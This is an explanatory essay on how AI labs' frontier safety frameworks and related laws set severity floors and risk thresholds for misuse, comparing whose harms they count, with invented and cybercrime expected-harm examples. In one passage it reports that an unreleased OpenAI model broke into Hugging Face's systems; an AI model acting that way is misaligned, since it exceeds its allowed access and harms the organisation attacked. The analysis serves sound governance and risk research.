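# Whose harms count when AI labs set acceptable misuse risk for a release

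## How a release threshold turns possible victims into a decision

Companies that build frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable available) decide before each release whether the model is safe enough. Part of that decision concerns misuse, where a person uses the model to harm others, for instance by breaking into a computer network or making a weapon. Misuse is distinct from harm the model causes on its own. Many large developers have published the policy they follow, known as a frontier safety framework, which describes the dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. These frameworks are fairly specific about what a dangerous model can do, and some exclude harms below a certain size, but they contain almost nothing on who gets hurt.

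Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023. Under the original design, as described in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by the AI governance research centre GovAI, each level of ability came with a set of protections, and Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put them in place before reaching the next level. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write similar frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, compares twelve policies published by December 2025. Nine set levels of dangerous ability, and nine gave conditions for halting a deployment. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework that describes their thresholds.

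### From a threat to a release

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) divides the process into five stages: identify the risks, test the model's abilities, add safeguards, assess the remaining risk, and decide whether to accept it.

Analysts identify risks by building threat models, which describe how someone might use an AI model to cause serious harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes two approaches in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Analysts can start from a disaster, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and work out how a model might help cause it, or they can start from what the model can do and work out what harm could follow. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a criminal group of moderate means that wants to extort small and medium-sized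 businesses by locking their files. The group uses AI to collect email addresses, generate the malware and write convincing phishing messages. Each step takes less skill and time, so the group attacks more often and succeeds more often, and the businesses lose more money.

At this stage, the victims are still identified as small firms that lose money. But developers also exclude many possible victims here, because they write thresholds only for threats that could cause severe harm. A framework's severity floor is the minimum harm it takes into account, measured in deaths or money. The Forum mentions economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars, far more than the ransomware group could cause to any one small firm. The floor can be unclear even within one company. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently from its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which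 the company wrote with legal requirements in mind.

For the threats that remain, Google works out the smallest set of abilities a model would need to carry one out. This is a capability threshold, and reaching it triggers stronger safeguards or a halt. Google tests the model with the extra tools and computing power that people would probably add to it, and sets a lower warning level so that a model does not cross the threshold between two rounds of testing. OpenAI published its own findings at this stage in 2026. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* reported that OpenAI could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached Critical, the higher of its two thresholds for cyber ability. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* concluded that it had. With suitable tools and access, Astra could find previously unknown security holes and work out how to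 exploit them against many systems with strong defences, without a human directing every stage.

If a model falls short of every threshold, Google deems its risk acceptable and the process stops. A model can help with some crimes without reaching any threshold. A company may still deal with those crimes under its other policies, but the decision under the framework does not count the harm to their victims.

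When a model crosses the threshold, the developer adds safeguards. Some protect the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. Others limit what users can get from the model, for example by training it to refuse certain requests and monitoring how people use it. Much also depends on the release condition, or how the developer makes the model available: for internal use only, to vetted users, as a public service, or as weights that anyone can download. OpenAI will not deploy a model at its lower threshold, High, until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

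The risk that remains after all this is the residual risk, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it. Google considers how well the safeguards work, how wide the release is, how often similar events have happened and how severe they were, and what other public models already offer. That last factor concerns marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people could already do without it. The Frontier Model Forum adds "societal resilience", which is about as close as the procedure comes to considering the people who might be harmed. Google concedes that much of this involves subjective analysis.

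At OpenAI, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The company was preparing a new version of these rules in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and an officer responsible for the policy make the final decision. The board and a separate trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk. Anthropic also commits to explaining, in reports every three to six months, whether and why it believes the benefits justify the risks. Everyone with a vote in these procedures belongs to the company or to a body that oversees it. Ziosi and colleagues list as an unsolved problem how to involve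 the people a decision affects in a way that changes what the company does.

### Thresholds of ability and thresholds of risk

Unlike a capability threshold, which concerns the model, a risk threshold is a stated amount of risk to the world, such as a probability of a given number of deaths, above which a release is unacceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) sketches one for cybercrime, under which the likelihood of criminals using a system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. Regulators in older industries already use risk thresholds. The US aviation regulator wants failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year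 as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

AI developers mostly do not base release decisions on estimates of how many people would be hurt, and they have a decent reason. A company can test whether its model finds software flaws, but the number of people hurt as a result depends on how many criminals want to use the model, how competent they are and how well prepared their targets are. Past incidents provide little data on any of these. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that a company choose a risk threshold on principle, use a risk model to work out what level of ability would breach it, and then rely mainly on that capability threshold when making decisions. Two years later, Ziosi and colleagues found that companies relied mostly on capability thresholds, often with little attention to outside factors such as who the attackers are.

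*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the labs' thresholds for cyberattacks. Google's September 2025 threshold depended on whether a model gave attackers enough help to produce additional expected harm "at severe scale". OpenAI's High threshold depends on whether the model automates attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or automates the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. A model can therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google's. Anthropic had a cyber category without a settled threshold, and dropped the category in February 2026.

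Victims hardly figure in either wording. In OpenAI's, they appear only as targets, distinguished by how hard they are to attack, and the first half of the definition covers reasonably hardened ones. A hospital running software ten years out of date is presumably not reasonably hardened, and a model would need less ability to break into it. Google's wording mentions harm, which implies victims, but only the scale of the harm matters.

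A risk threshold can account for who would be harmed and how many people would be harmed at once. Many regulators set separate limits for individual risk, the yearly chance that one particular exposed person is killed or seriously harmed, and societal risk, the yearly chance that a single event harms many people. In the United States, oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits for risks to vulnerable people in schools, hospitals and prisons. Koessler and colleagues point out that the choice of criterion can reflect an ethical viewpoint, which the people choosing rarely state.

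### Expected harm

A risk threshold needs an amount of risk to compare with the limit. Anterola and colleagues use expected harm, which in its simplest form is the product of three numbers:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that each attempt succeeds × harm from each success

If criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, one in fifty succeeds, and each success costs the victim $100,000, the expected harm is 1,000 × 0.02 × $100,000, or $2 million a year. An analyst repeats this calculation for every way of misusing the model and adds up the results. To find what AI contributes, the analyst subtracts the total calculated the same way for a world without AI. A multiplier accounts for how the model is released. Anterola and colleagues set it at 1 for a model that people reach through a public service and lower where the developer restricts access. For downloadable weights it can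 exceed 1, since users can copy the model and remove its safeguards.

Victims affect all three numbers. The harm from each successful attack depends on how many people it reaches and how badly it hurts them. Victims' defensive capacity, meaning their ability to prevent, withstand and recover from an attack, largely determines the chance of success. It also affects the harm, since a clinic with good backups reopens sooner. The number of attempts depends partly on the victims too, because criminals prefer targets that are rich or easy.

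Multiplying the numbers, though, hides the reasons behind them. Suppose the 1,000 attempts above were against firms whose security teams stop 49 attacks in 50. If criminals instead made 40 attempts on rural clinics and got in half the time, at the same cost per success, the total would be 40 × 0.5 × $100,000, which is again $2 million. Anyone who sees only the total cannot tell whether firms or clinics will pay it, or whether a $100,000 loss would be a temporary setback for the victim or put it out of business.

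The unit used to measure harm also affects which victims are counted. Anterola and colleagues fix a unit in advance for each type of risk. If the unit is dollars, a patient who dies while a hospital's systems are down is counted only if the analyst has assigned a dollar value to the death. Someone who loses a pension to fraud is not counted at all if the unit is deaths.

### Three invented misuses

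Suppose a developer has tested a new model and added safeguards, but still cannot fully prevent three kinds of misuse. The figures below are invented.

| Misuse | What happens | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| A | An attack that would kill 20,000 people, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year | 2 deaths |
| B | Fraud that takes $2,000 from each of 200,000 people every year | $400 million |
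| C | 20 ransomware attacks a year on poorly defended hospitals serving 400,000 patients, each causing one death and $5 million of damage | 20 deaths and $100 million |

Only A is something people would call a catastrophe, and it kills no one in 9,999 years out of 10,000. C kills ten times as many people on average, one at a time, every year. Its victims are patients, who have little say over how well their hospital protects its computers. B kills nobody and does by far the most financial damage, but a $2,000 loss that only annoys one victim is several months' rent for another. The figures also don't show how much of this harm would happen without the model, since criminals committed fraud and attacked hospitals long before they had AI.

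Which of the three should hold back the release depends on how one counts harms. One approach is to count only catastrophes, as developers largely do in their frameworks, and leave anything below the severity floor to other policies. Another is to count every expected harm equally, which relies on aggregation, or adding harms to different people, whoever they are, into one total that can be compared with another. A third is to count only the harm a release adds, by subtracting the harm criminals would do anyway, and set that against the model's benefits. A fourth is to give extra weight to harms to the poorly defended by applying a distributional weight, a multiplier that makes the same loss count more when it falls on a worse-off person. A fifth is to limit the risk to each person, which rules out a release that leaves anyone with too high a yearly chance of death or serious harm, however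 small the total.

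## Counting only catastrophes: the view in the labs' frameworks

AI developers come closest to the view that only catastrophes should hold back a release, but they disagree about how severe a harm must be to count as one. OpenAI has published two different thresholds, one of just over 50 deaths and one of thousands, while Anthropic and Google give no figure.

### OpenAI's two floors

OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, version 2 from April 2025, covers risks of "severe harm". OpenAI defines this as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The company explains in a footnote that it set the bar high so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

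Severity isn't enough to bring a risk fully under the framework. OpenAI tracks an ability closely only if the risk it creates meets five criteria, which the company based partly on an earlier framework of Meta's:

- Plausible: analysts can identify a causal path from the ability to a severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: at least one plausible threat model ends in harm above the floor.
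- Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome with the tools of about 2021, at least not on that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability on this basis: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It does not track nuclear and radiological abilities, although a nuclear weapon could kill thousands of people. It puts those in a separate group, "Research Categories", which need more study or don't yet meet the criteria for some other reason. OpenAI has set no capability thresholds for them, and plans to strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government if a model proves to have such abilities. Whether a possible victim counts therefore depends partly on whether anyone has worked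 out how to test for the threat. OpenAI also dropped persuasion in version 2 because its harms did not fit the definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi found this argument unpersuasive in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*.

In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The severe harms it covers include any single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or to $1 billion of property damage or losses. When it announced the document, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. But the legal document has a lower threshold for severity, so an attack that killed 500 people would meet it without meeting the Preparedness Framework's.

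The lower floor doesn't seem to have changed what OpenAI tests for. In the newer document, the company sorts models into three tiers of ability for each of cyberattacks, weapons such as biological ones, and loss of control, but it has not yet settled on tiers for manipulation. OpenAI lowered the floor by a factor of at least 40 for deaths and at least 200 for money, yet the top two tiers for cyberattacks and for biological weapons match the High and Critical thresholds of the Preparedness Framework almost word for word. If the company had worked backwards from an amount of harm to a level of ability, such different floors would probably have produced different tiers. More likely, it chose the abilities that worried it and used the figures to explain roughly why. The lowest cyber tier includes help with "coordinated campaigns affecting multiple organizations", which could well describe a gang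 that attacks twenty hospitals.

OpenAI announced a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and after early evidence on Astra's cyber abilities. Most of the existing document dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced changes to monitoring, alignment and security during training, but the company said nothing about changing its definition of severe harm. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* shows that the company was still working on a framework for its training practices in late September. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework was still the published text in early December. OpenAI had used its severe-harm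 test in September to judge Astra's safeguards sufficient for release.

### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic declines to define "catastrophic" with a number. In version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect in July 2026, the company uses the word in its plain meaning, for the most severe harms that advanced AI could cause, such as existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It comes closest to a figure for novel chemical and biological weapons, where it means events with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Countries have reported more than seven million deaths from COVID-19, so this benchmark is far above both of OpenAI's floors. For existing weapons, Anthropic asks only whether they have serious potential for catastrophic damage.

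Anthropic does want a number in law. In a June 2026 proposal for legislation, it recommended a definition of catastrophic risk in line with California's, which has one (Anthropic, 2026). This is compatible with leaving a number out of its own policy, since a court needs a line it can apply and a company may prefer to use its judgement. But an outsider can't tell from the policy whether Anthropic would count an attack that killed 5,000 people.

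Google distinguishes "severe" harm from "significant" harm but doesn't give a number for either. Its framework covered only severe harm until April 2026, when version 3.1 added a lower level for models that would give people with low to medium resources enough help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks to create a material risk of significant harm. Google has no such level for cyberattacks or manipulation, though it may add more. The risk of a poisoning that fell short of severe harm could therefore delay a release, even though the risk of a hospital cyberattack that killed the same number of people could not.

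Google's cyber threshold is hard to apply to small harms. It depends on the expected harm from "high impact cyber attacks", summed over many possible events, so many moderate attacks could in principle add up to harm on a severe scale. But if each attack must be "high impact" to count, the moderate ones are left out of the sum.

Meta published its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* in April 2026 and describes it as a more rigorous version of the company's first framework (*Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, 2026). The new framework concerns abilities that could lead to "severe, large-scale outcomes" and currently covers catastrophic risks in chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control. The first framework, from February 2025, listed specific disasters, including widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams. Including scams is unusual among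 these documents, because the damage comes from many separate thefts.

### What the law counts

California's Senate Bill 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one where a model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The harm must also come from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Because of the oversight condition, a cyberattack in which hackers closely direct the model at every step seems to fall outside the definition, however many people it kills. That is a large omission when the concern is misuse by people.

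Large developers must publish a framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. The law does not itself forbid them to release a dangerous model. Some incidents have a much lower threshold of harm for reporting. For example, a developer must report a theft of model weights that leads to a single death or injury.

New York's legislature originally passed the RAISE Act with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and a ban on releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. Amendments brought the act into line with California's law by removing the ban and adopting the same threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The amended act applies from January 2027.

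The EU's AI Act sets no minimum number of casualties for a systemic risk. It defines one as a risk that comes from the most capable general-purpose models, can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the European market through a model's reach or its effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Because the definition includes fundamental rights, mass surveillance or discrimination that killed no one and damaged no property could count in Europe, but not in California. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk and agree to go ahead with a model only if it meets them.

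| Document | Severity floor | What counts | Single incident only? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework v2 | Thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Deaths, grave injuries, economic damage | Not stated | No release until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion | Deaths, property damage and losses | Yes | No release while the remaining risk is above acceptable levels |
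| Anthropic, policy v3.4 | No number; COVID-19 as yardstick for novel weapons | The most severe harms, in the plain meaning of "catastrophic" | Not stated | Regular public reports on whether benefits justify risks |
| Google, framework v3.1 | "Severe" harm; "significant" harm for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks | Not specified | Not stated | No public release until the remaining risk is acceptable |
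| Meta, framework v2 | "Severe, large-scale outcomes" | Catastrophic outcomes in three areas | Not stated | Meta manages and prepares for the risk |
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion | Deaths, serious injuries, property | Yes | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Same as California | Same as California | Yes | Similar to California, from 2027 |
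| EU Code of Practice | No number | Health, safety, security, rights, society | No | Go ahead only if the risk meets the developer's own criteria |

### The case for a floor

A company has a limited number of people who can test for dangerous abilities, and little time before each release. OpenAI believes that only a limited number of abilities could create new risks of severe harm, and it aims to take particular care with those. That care takes a lot of computing power and time. In August 2026 OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring of models in training and testing used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored, and it had paused some training for two weeks while it improved security. A developer that treated every possible scam as a reason for measures like these would release very little or, more likely, keep releasing models and apply the measures carelessly to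 everything.

This is a good argument for dealing with catastrophes first, but a weaker one for ignoring smaller threats, since a company could study the worst threats in depth and still roughly estimate the others before deciding.

Supporters of a floor can also point out that some harms can't be undone. A model at OpenAI's Critical biological threshold might help an expert create a new pathogen as dangerous as the worst known ones. OpenAI thinks this could kill millions of people and that society would have few safeguards against it. A business hit by ransomware, by contrast, can restore its files, claim on its insurance and call the police.

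Death is as permanent for one patient who dies because a hospital lost its computers as it is for each of a million victims of a catastrophe. But a catastrophe also damages the hospitals, governments and supply chains that would otherwise help the survivors, so one disaster leads to others. If that is the reason for counting only harms above a floor, the floor should be set at the point where institutions begin to fail. Anthropic's "destabilization of global systems" fits this reasoning fairly well, but a floor of 50 deaths does not, because the institutions of almost any country would survive an attack that killed 51 people.

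Another argument is that a developer can learn from harms that are small and frequent. It sees how criminals use the model, bans them and improves the safeguards, which makes the next potential victims safer. A developer can't rely on this kind of trial and error with a pandemic. OpenAI notes that it learns a lot about existing risks from past releases, but that new risks of severe harm may call for strong safeguards against things that have never happened. It follows that a company should do its hardest thinking about catastrophes before release and can handle many other harms afterwards. OpenAI already takes this approach to manipulation, where it believes monitoring after release may work better than testing before.

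I find no reason in this to leave out smaller harms when a developer can't correct its mistakes. A company that hosts a model for the public can change the safeguards overnight, but it can't do that once people have downloaded the weights. The argument that developers can learn from their mistakes is therefore much weaker for downloadable models. Even with a hosted model, people are harmed before the company learns anything, and it learns only if someone traces the crime back to the model.

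Developers also answer that they have other policies for smaller harms. Anthropic refers to its Usage Policy and its research on social impacts, Google to its wider responsibility practices, and OpenAI to safety measures that cover many harms below the floor. These policies may help victims of fraud a great deal, and Google says its practices may lead to stricter safeguards than its framework requires. But the frameworks do not make a release conditional on how well the other policies work, so a company can fully comply with its framework even if those policies fail.

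Perhaps the best argument for a floor is that it is a useful shortcut. If rare disasters cause nearly all the expected harm from misuse, a company that counts only disasters will get almost the right total with much less work, without having to assume that small harms are unimportant. The shortcut gives the wrong total for the three invented misuses in the previous section, because the catastrophic attack, A, causes 2 expected deaths a year and the hospital attacks, C, cause 20. But the figure for A depends on a 1 in 10,000 chance that nobody could measure. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, A would also cause 20 expected deaths a year, and at 1 in 100 it would cause 200. Someone who doubts that analysts can estimate the chance of an unprecedented attack to within a factor of ten has a decent reason to worry about A first.

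### What the floors leave out

In all the casualty figures, a death counts the same whether the victim was rich or poor, and whether they lived in California or Bangladesh. Many people would call this equal treatment fair, and the view shares it with counting every harm equally, at least for harms above the floor.

The money figures are less equal, because an attack reaches $1 billion sooner where property is expensive. Destroying 2,000 homes worth $500,000 each would reach that figure. An attack that destroyed 50,000 homes worth $10,000 each would do $500 million in damage and fall below the floor, although it would leave 25 times as many households homeless.

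The floors also don't account for how well people can defend themselves. Google considers defence when it decides how strongly to protect a model's weights from theft, but mainly as a reason for less protection. It considers higher levels of security probably unwarranted for models that reach its cyber threshold, because they would hinder innovation and because automated defences and "social adaptation" could reduce the damage if someone stole the weights. That may be right for a bank with a large security team, but a rural clinic that buys new software once a decade will adapt more slowly, and the threshold doesn't distinguish between them.

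Where a floor has one figure for people and another for money, reaching either is enough, but the two kinds of harm are not added together. An attack that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would fall below both of California's figures, while one that killed 51 people and destroyed nothing would be above the floor. If the two figures in each floor are taken to be equally bad, California's floor implies about $20 million per person killed or seriously injured. The Preparedness Framework implies about $100 million, if "thousands" and "hundreds of billions" mean two thousand and two hundred billion. These amounts shouldn't be read as anyone's considered value for a life, and they suggest that nobody derived the floors from one.

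The single-incident rule excludes more victims than any of this. In California, and in OpenAI's legal framework, a developer looks at each incident separately, so harm spread over many incidents is never added together. Suppose criminals used a model to attack 1,000 hospitals a year, with one death and $5 million of damage each time. The total would be 1,000 deaths and $5 billion, but no incident would come near the floor. If a single piece of malware did the same harm to the same hospitals in one night, that incident would be far above the floor. Much therefore depends on what counts as one incident, since a gang's year-long campaign could be one incident or a thousand.

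The Preparedness Framework has no explicit rule of this kind. At the High cyber threshold, OpenAI is partly concerned about the combined harm from many events, because a model could greatly increase the volume of existing attacks. Safeguards against that increase would also protect small victims, even if OpenAI adopted them to prevent total damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

### The three misuses under these floors

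Misuse A, the attack that would kill 20,000 people, is above both of OpenAI's floors. In California and New York, whether it counts also depends on the method. A biological attack with expert-level help from the model would count, but a cyberattack that people directed closely might not. Under Anthropic's policy, it is debatable whether even Misuse A counts, because 20,000 deaths is far fewer than COVID-19 caused.

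Misuse B, fraud that takes $2,000 from each of 200,000 people, is below every numerical floor. Its yearly total of $400 million is less than half of California's $1 billion floor. Even a total ten times larger would not meet that floor, because each theft is a separate incident. Misuse B fits best in Meta's 2025 category for large-scale fraud, if $400 million a year is widespread enough. Misuse C, the ransomware attacks on hospitals, kills 20 people a year and costs $100 million. Both the individual attacks and the yearly total fall below the numerical floors.

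So only A exceeds the numerical floors, but it doesn't necessarily stop the release. A severity floor determines which harms a company considers, and the company must still decide how likely is too likely. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, without specifying a probability. A developer might reasonably decide that a 1 in 10,000 chance per year is small enough. It would then release the model after considering 2 expected deaths a year, but not the other 20 expected deaths and $500 million of losses.

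## Counting every expected harm equally

Someone who finds it arbitrary to ignore harms below a severity floor can instead add up all the harm that people are expected to do with the model, counting each death and each dollar the same whoever bears it. If the total exceeds a limit, the release is unacceptable. A pandemic is still worse than a ransomware attack on a clinic, but only because it does more harm.

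### The case for one total

A limit on total expected harm counts every victim equally unless it includes an exception. Koessler and colleagues, who made the first full case for risk thresholds in frontier AI in 2024, don't argue that victims must count equally. But they accept that risk thresholds may draw most strongly on the principle of utility, which concerns general welfare more than individual liberties.

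Their main argument is that society cares about harm, and a model's abilities are only a rough guide to it. A company that limits an ability may hold back a model that would hurt nobody. A limit on harm also lets the company measure cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit, set the same limit for both, and put its safety staff where they will prevent the most harm. With capability thresholds alone, it may unintentionally tolerate far more harm from one threat than from another. Choosing the limit in advance also makes it harder for executives to see an estimate of harm and then decide that it is acceptable.

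Koessler and colleagues want companies to measure increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. By the same reasoning, a small percentage rise in a very common crime can do more harm than a large percentage rise in a rare one.

A single total also prevents a company from accepting many small risks one at a time. The US regulator of rocket launches used to limit the risks from debris, toxic gas and blast separately, at 30 in a million each. It later set one limit of 100 in a million for all three together, about the sum of the old limits. An AI developer that judges each threat separately, or each incident as in California, has no such overall limit.

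Koessler and colleagues think a limit on AI risk may need to cover the whole world, since companies sell their models globally and attackers can reach any computer on the internet. Someone killed in an attack in Nairobi would then count as much as someone killed in San Francisco. By comparison, the US nuclear regulator considers people within 50 miles of a power plant when it limits the risk to society.

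Equal counting also treats deaths the same whether people die together or separately, and some regulators disagree. The Dutch nuclear regulator tolerates an accident that kills 10 people at a rate of 1 in 100,000 a year, but tolerates one that kills 100 only at 1 in 10 million. It therefore allows a tenth as many expected deaths from the larger accident as from the smaller one. A supporter of equal counting would call that a mistake, unless large accidents do further harm that the analysts have left out, for example by overwhelming hospitals.

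### Estimating the total

A limit on total harm is no use without a way to estimate the total. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each of which combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method.
2. Break each scenario down into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at every stage, and the damage from a successful attack.
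3. Estimate these numbers for a world without AI, using past incidents and statistics.
4. Choose indicators of what a model can do, usually its scores on standard tests.
5. Ask experts how the numbers would change if criminals had a model that could do tasks of a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers in a computer simulation that repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges, which gives a range for the yearly harm.

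The result is a claim such as "there is a 10% chance of more than $1 billion in damage a year", which a company can compare with a limit. Analysts can also use the method to find the stage of an attack where a safeguard would help most, according to the workshop report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026).

The choice of scenarios partly determines whose harms count. For cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues suggest taking the targets from government lists of critical infrastructure, such as finance, healthcare and transport. Their lists of attackers, targets and methods give 560 combinations, far too many to model, so they keep the plausible ones and favour those that have been common. A pensioner defrauded at home has no obvious place on a list of infrastructure sectors. This selection is also likely to leave out groups that criminals have rarely attacked, perhaps because they weren't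 worth the time before AI. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they favour familiar scenarios, and think new ones probably make up little of the risk over the next twelve months.

Expert judgement is also slow to collect. One scenario can take specialists up to a month of part-time work, so the team experimented with using language models to simulate security experts. In the companion paper on cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses.

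The method works less well for disasters. The experts' ranges cover their uncertainty about the average but not the full spread of possible outcomes, so Murray and colleagues expect the method to underestimate total harm when a few rare events cause most of it. They would model such events separately. This is a problem for the view that a catastrophe is just a larger amount of the same harm, because the estimate is likely to be too low for the events that the labs' frameworks were written to prevent.

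### A worked example: cybercrime

Anterola and colleagues use a simplified version of this method to estimate what would happen if the public had access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026.

Their baseline, the harm criminals do without AI, comes from *Global Cybercrime Damages* (2026), in which Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti reviewed 27 earlier estimates ranging from tens of billions of dollars a year to tens of trillions. They estimate the harm at about $500 billion: $200 billion in losses to individuals, $200 billion in losses and repair costs for businesses, and $100 billion in further spending on defence. They are 90% confident that the true figure lies between $100 billion and $1 trillion.

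Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion among ten attack routes. For each one, they apply the expected-harm formula to the extra attempts that AI would lead to. Phishing, where criminals trick people into giving away passwords, starts at 80 million attempts a year. They assume that AI adds 20%, or 16 million attempts, and that 12% of these succeed and cost the victim $10,000 each:

16 million × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion a year

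Adding up all ten routes gives $67.9 billion a year.

| Attackers | Main victims | Yearly harm without AI | Yearly harm added by a public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-skill criminals (4 routes) | Individuals and businesses, many of them small | $260 billion | $49.65 billion |
| Organised criminal groups (2 routes) | Larger companies | $150 billion | $18 billion |
| Elite teams and states (4 routes) | Well-defended organisations, software suppliers, infrastructure | $90 billion | $0.25 billion |
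| Total | | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

Low-skill crime makes up 73% of the added harm. Elite attacks add almost nothing, because Anterola and colleagues assume that AI would mostly draw less skilled people into attempting them, and that at least 99% of those attempts would fail. A model that could not carry out an advanced intrusion would still add about $49.9 billion in harm. The labs' cyber thresholds concern attacks on defended targets and newly discovered security holes, so a company that used this total would have to give far more attention to ordinary phishing and fraud.

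The 73% reflects the model's assumptions, however. Anterola and colleagues chose the figures for the ten routes so that they would add up to $500 billion, and they describe the large share of low-skill crime as a modelling choice. They also count only the extra attempts. If the criminals behind the existing 80 million phishing attempts also used AI, and their success rate rose from 10% to 12%, phishing alone would add $35.2 billion.

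### Why vetted access would have to cut exposure to 1.5%

Anterola and colleagues judge whether $67.9 billion is too much by comparing it with $1 billion, the figure in California's law. One billion is about 1.5% of 67.9 billion, so to stay under the limit, a company that gives the model only to vetted users would have to prevent about 98.5% of the harm a public release would add.

Having few customers is not enough to meet that target. Criminals can get in through stolen accounts, front companies or a dishonest employee of a legitimate customer, then try to get around the model's refusals. Someone could also steal the weights. The company would need to measure how often each of these happens, and Anterola and colleagues note that public data on some of them may not exist.

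They nevertheless assign a multiplier to each release condition. Downloadable weights double the harm of a public service, to $135.8 billion a year. A public service with stronger safety filters adds $39.3 billion, vetted access $320 million, and internal use less than $10 million. Vetted access passes easily on these figures, but the multipliers are unsourced guesses. If those for vetted access were a little over three times too low, the harm would exceed $1 billion. The 1.5% target also depends on how much cybercrime would cost without AI. At $100 billion a year, vetted access could let through about 7% of the harm, and at $1 trillion, only about 0.7%.

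Vetting would also change who the remaining victims are. Anterola and colleagues assume that vetting keeps out nearly all low-skill criminals but lets through 9% of the harm from state attackers, who can pose as legitimate customers. With vetting, low-skill crime falls from 73% of the added harm to about 45%, and organised groups that attack larger companies account for just over half. If the assumptions are roughly right, individuals and small firms gain the most from vetting.

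Even with the lowest baseline, a public release would add $13.6 billion of harm a year, far above the limit of $1 billion on gross harm. But this may be more a result of how low the limit is than of how dangerous the model is. Lukosiute and colleagues calculate that a rise of only 0.2% in cybercrime would add $1 billion of harm. The online post *Is cybercrime really costing trillions per year* asks whether the same reasoning would ban useful improvements to ordinary software, since with a baseline this large, anything that makes criminals 1% more productive does billions of dollars of harm. It is hard to see how a company could release any good general-purpose tool under such a limit. A supporter of equal counting could choose a higher limit, or subtract the tool's benefits, which leads to a different view.

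Anterola and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to add up the harm, but they would use a test of ability, rather than the dollar total, to decide which releases need stronger safeguards. Their rule covers any model that can complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network, and they say it would stand even if the harm estimates changed. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

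### How far to trust the figures

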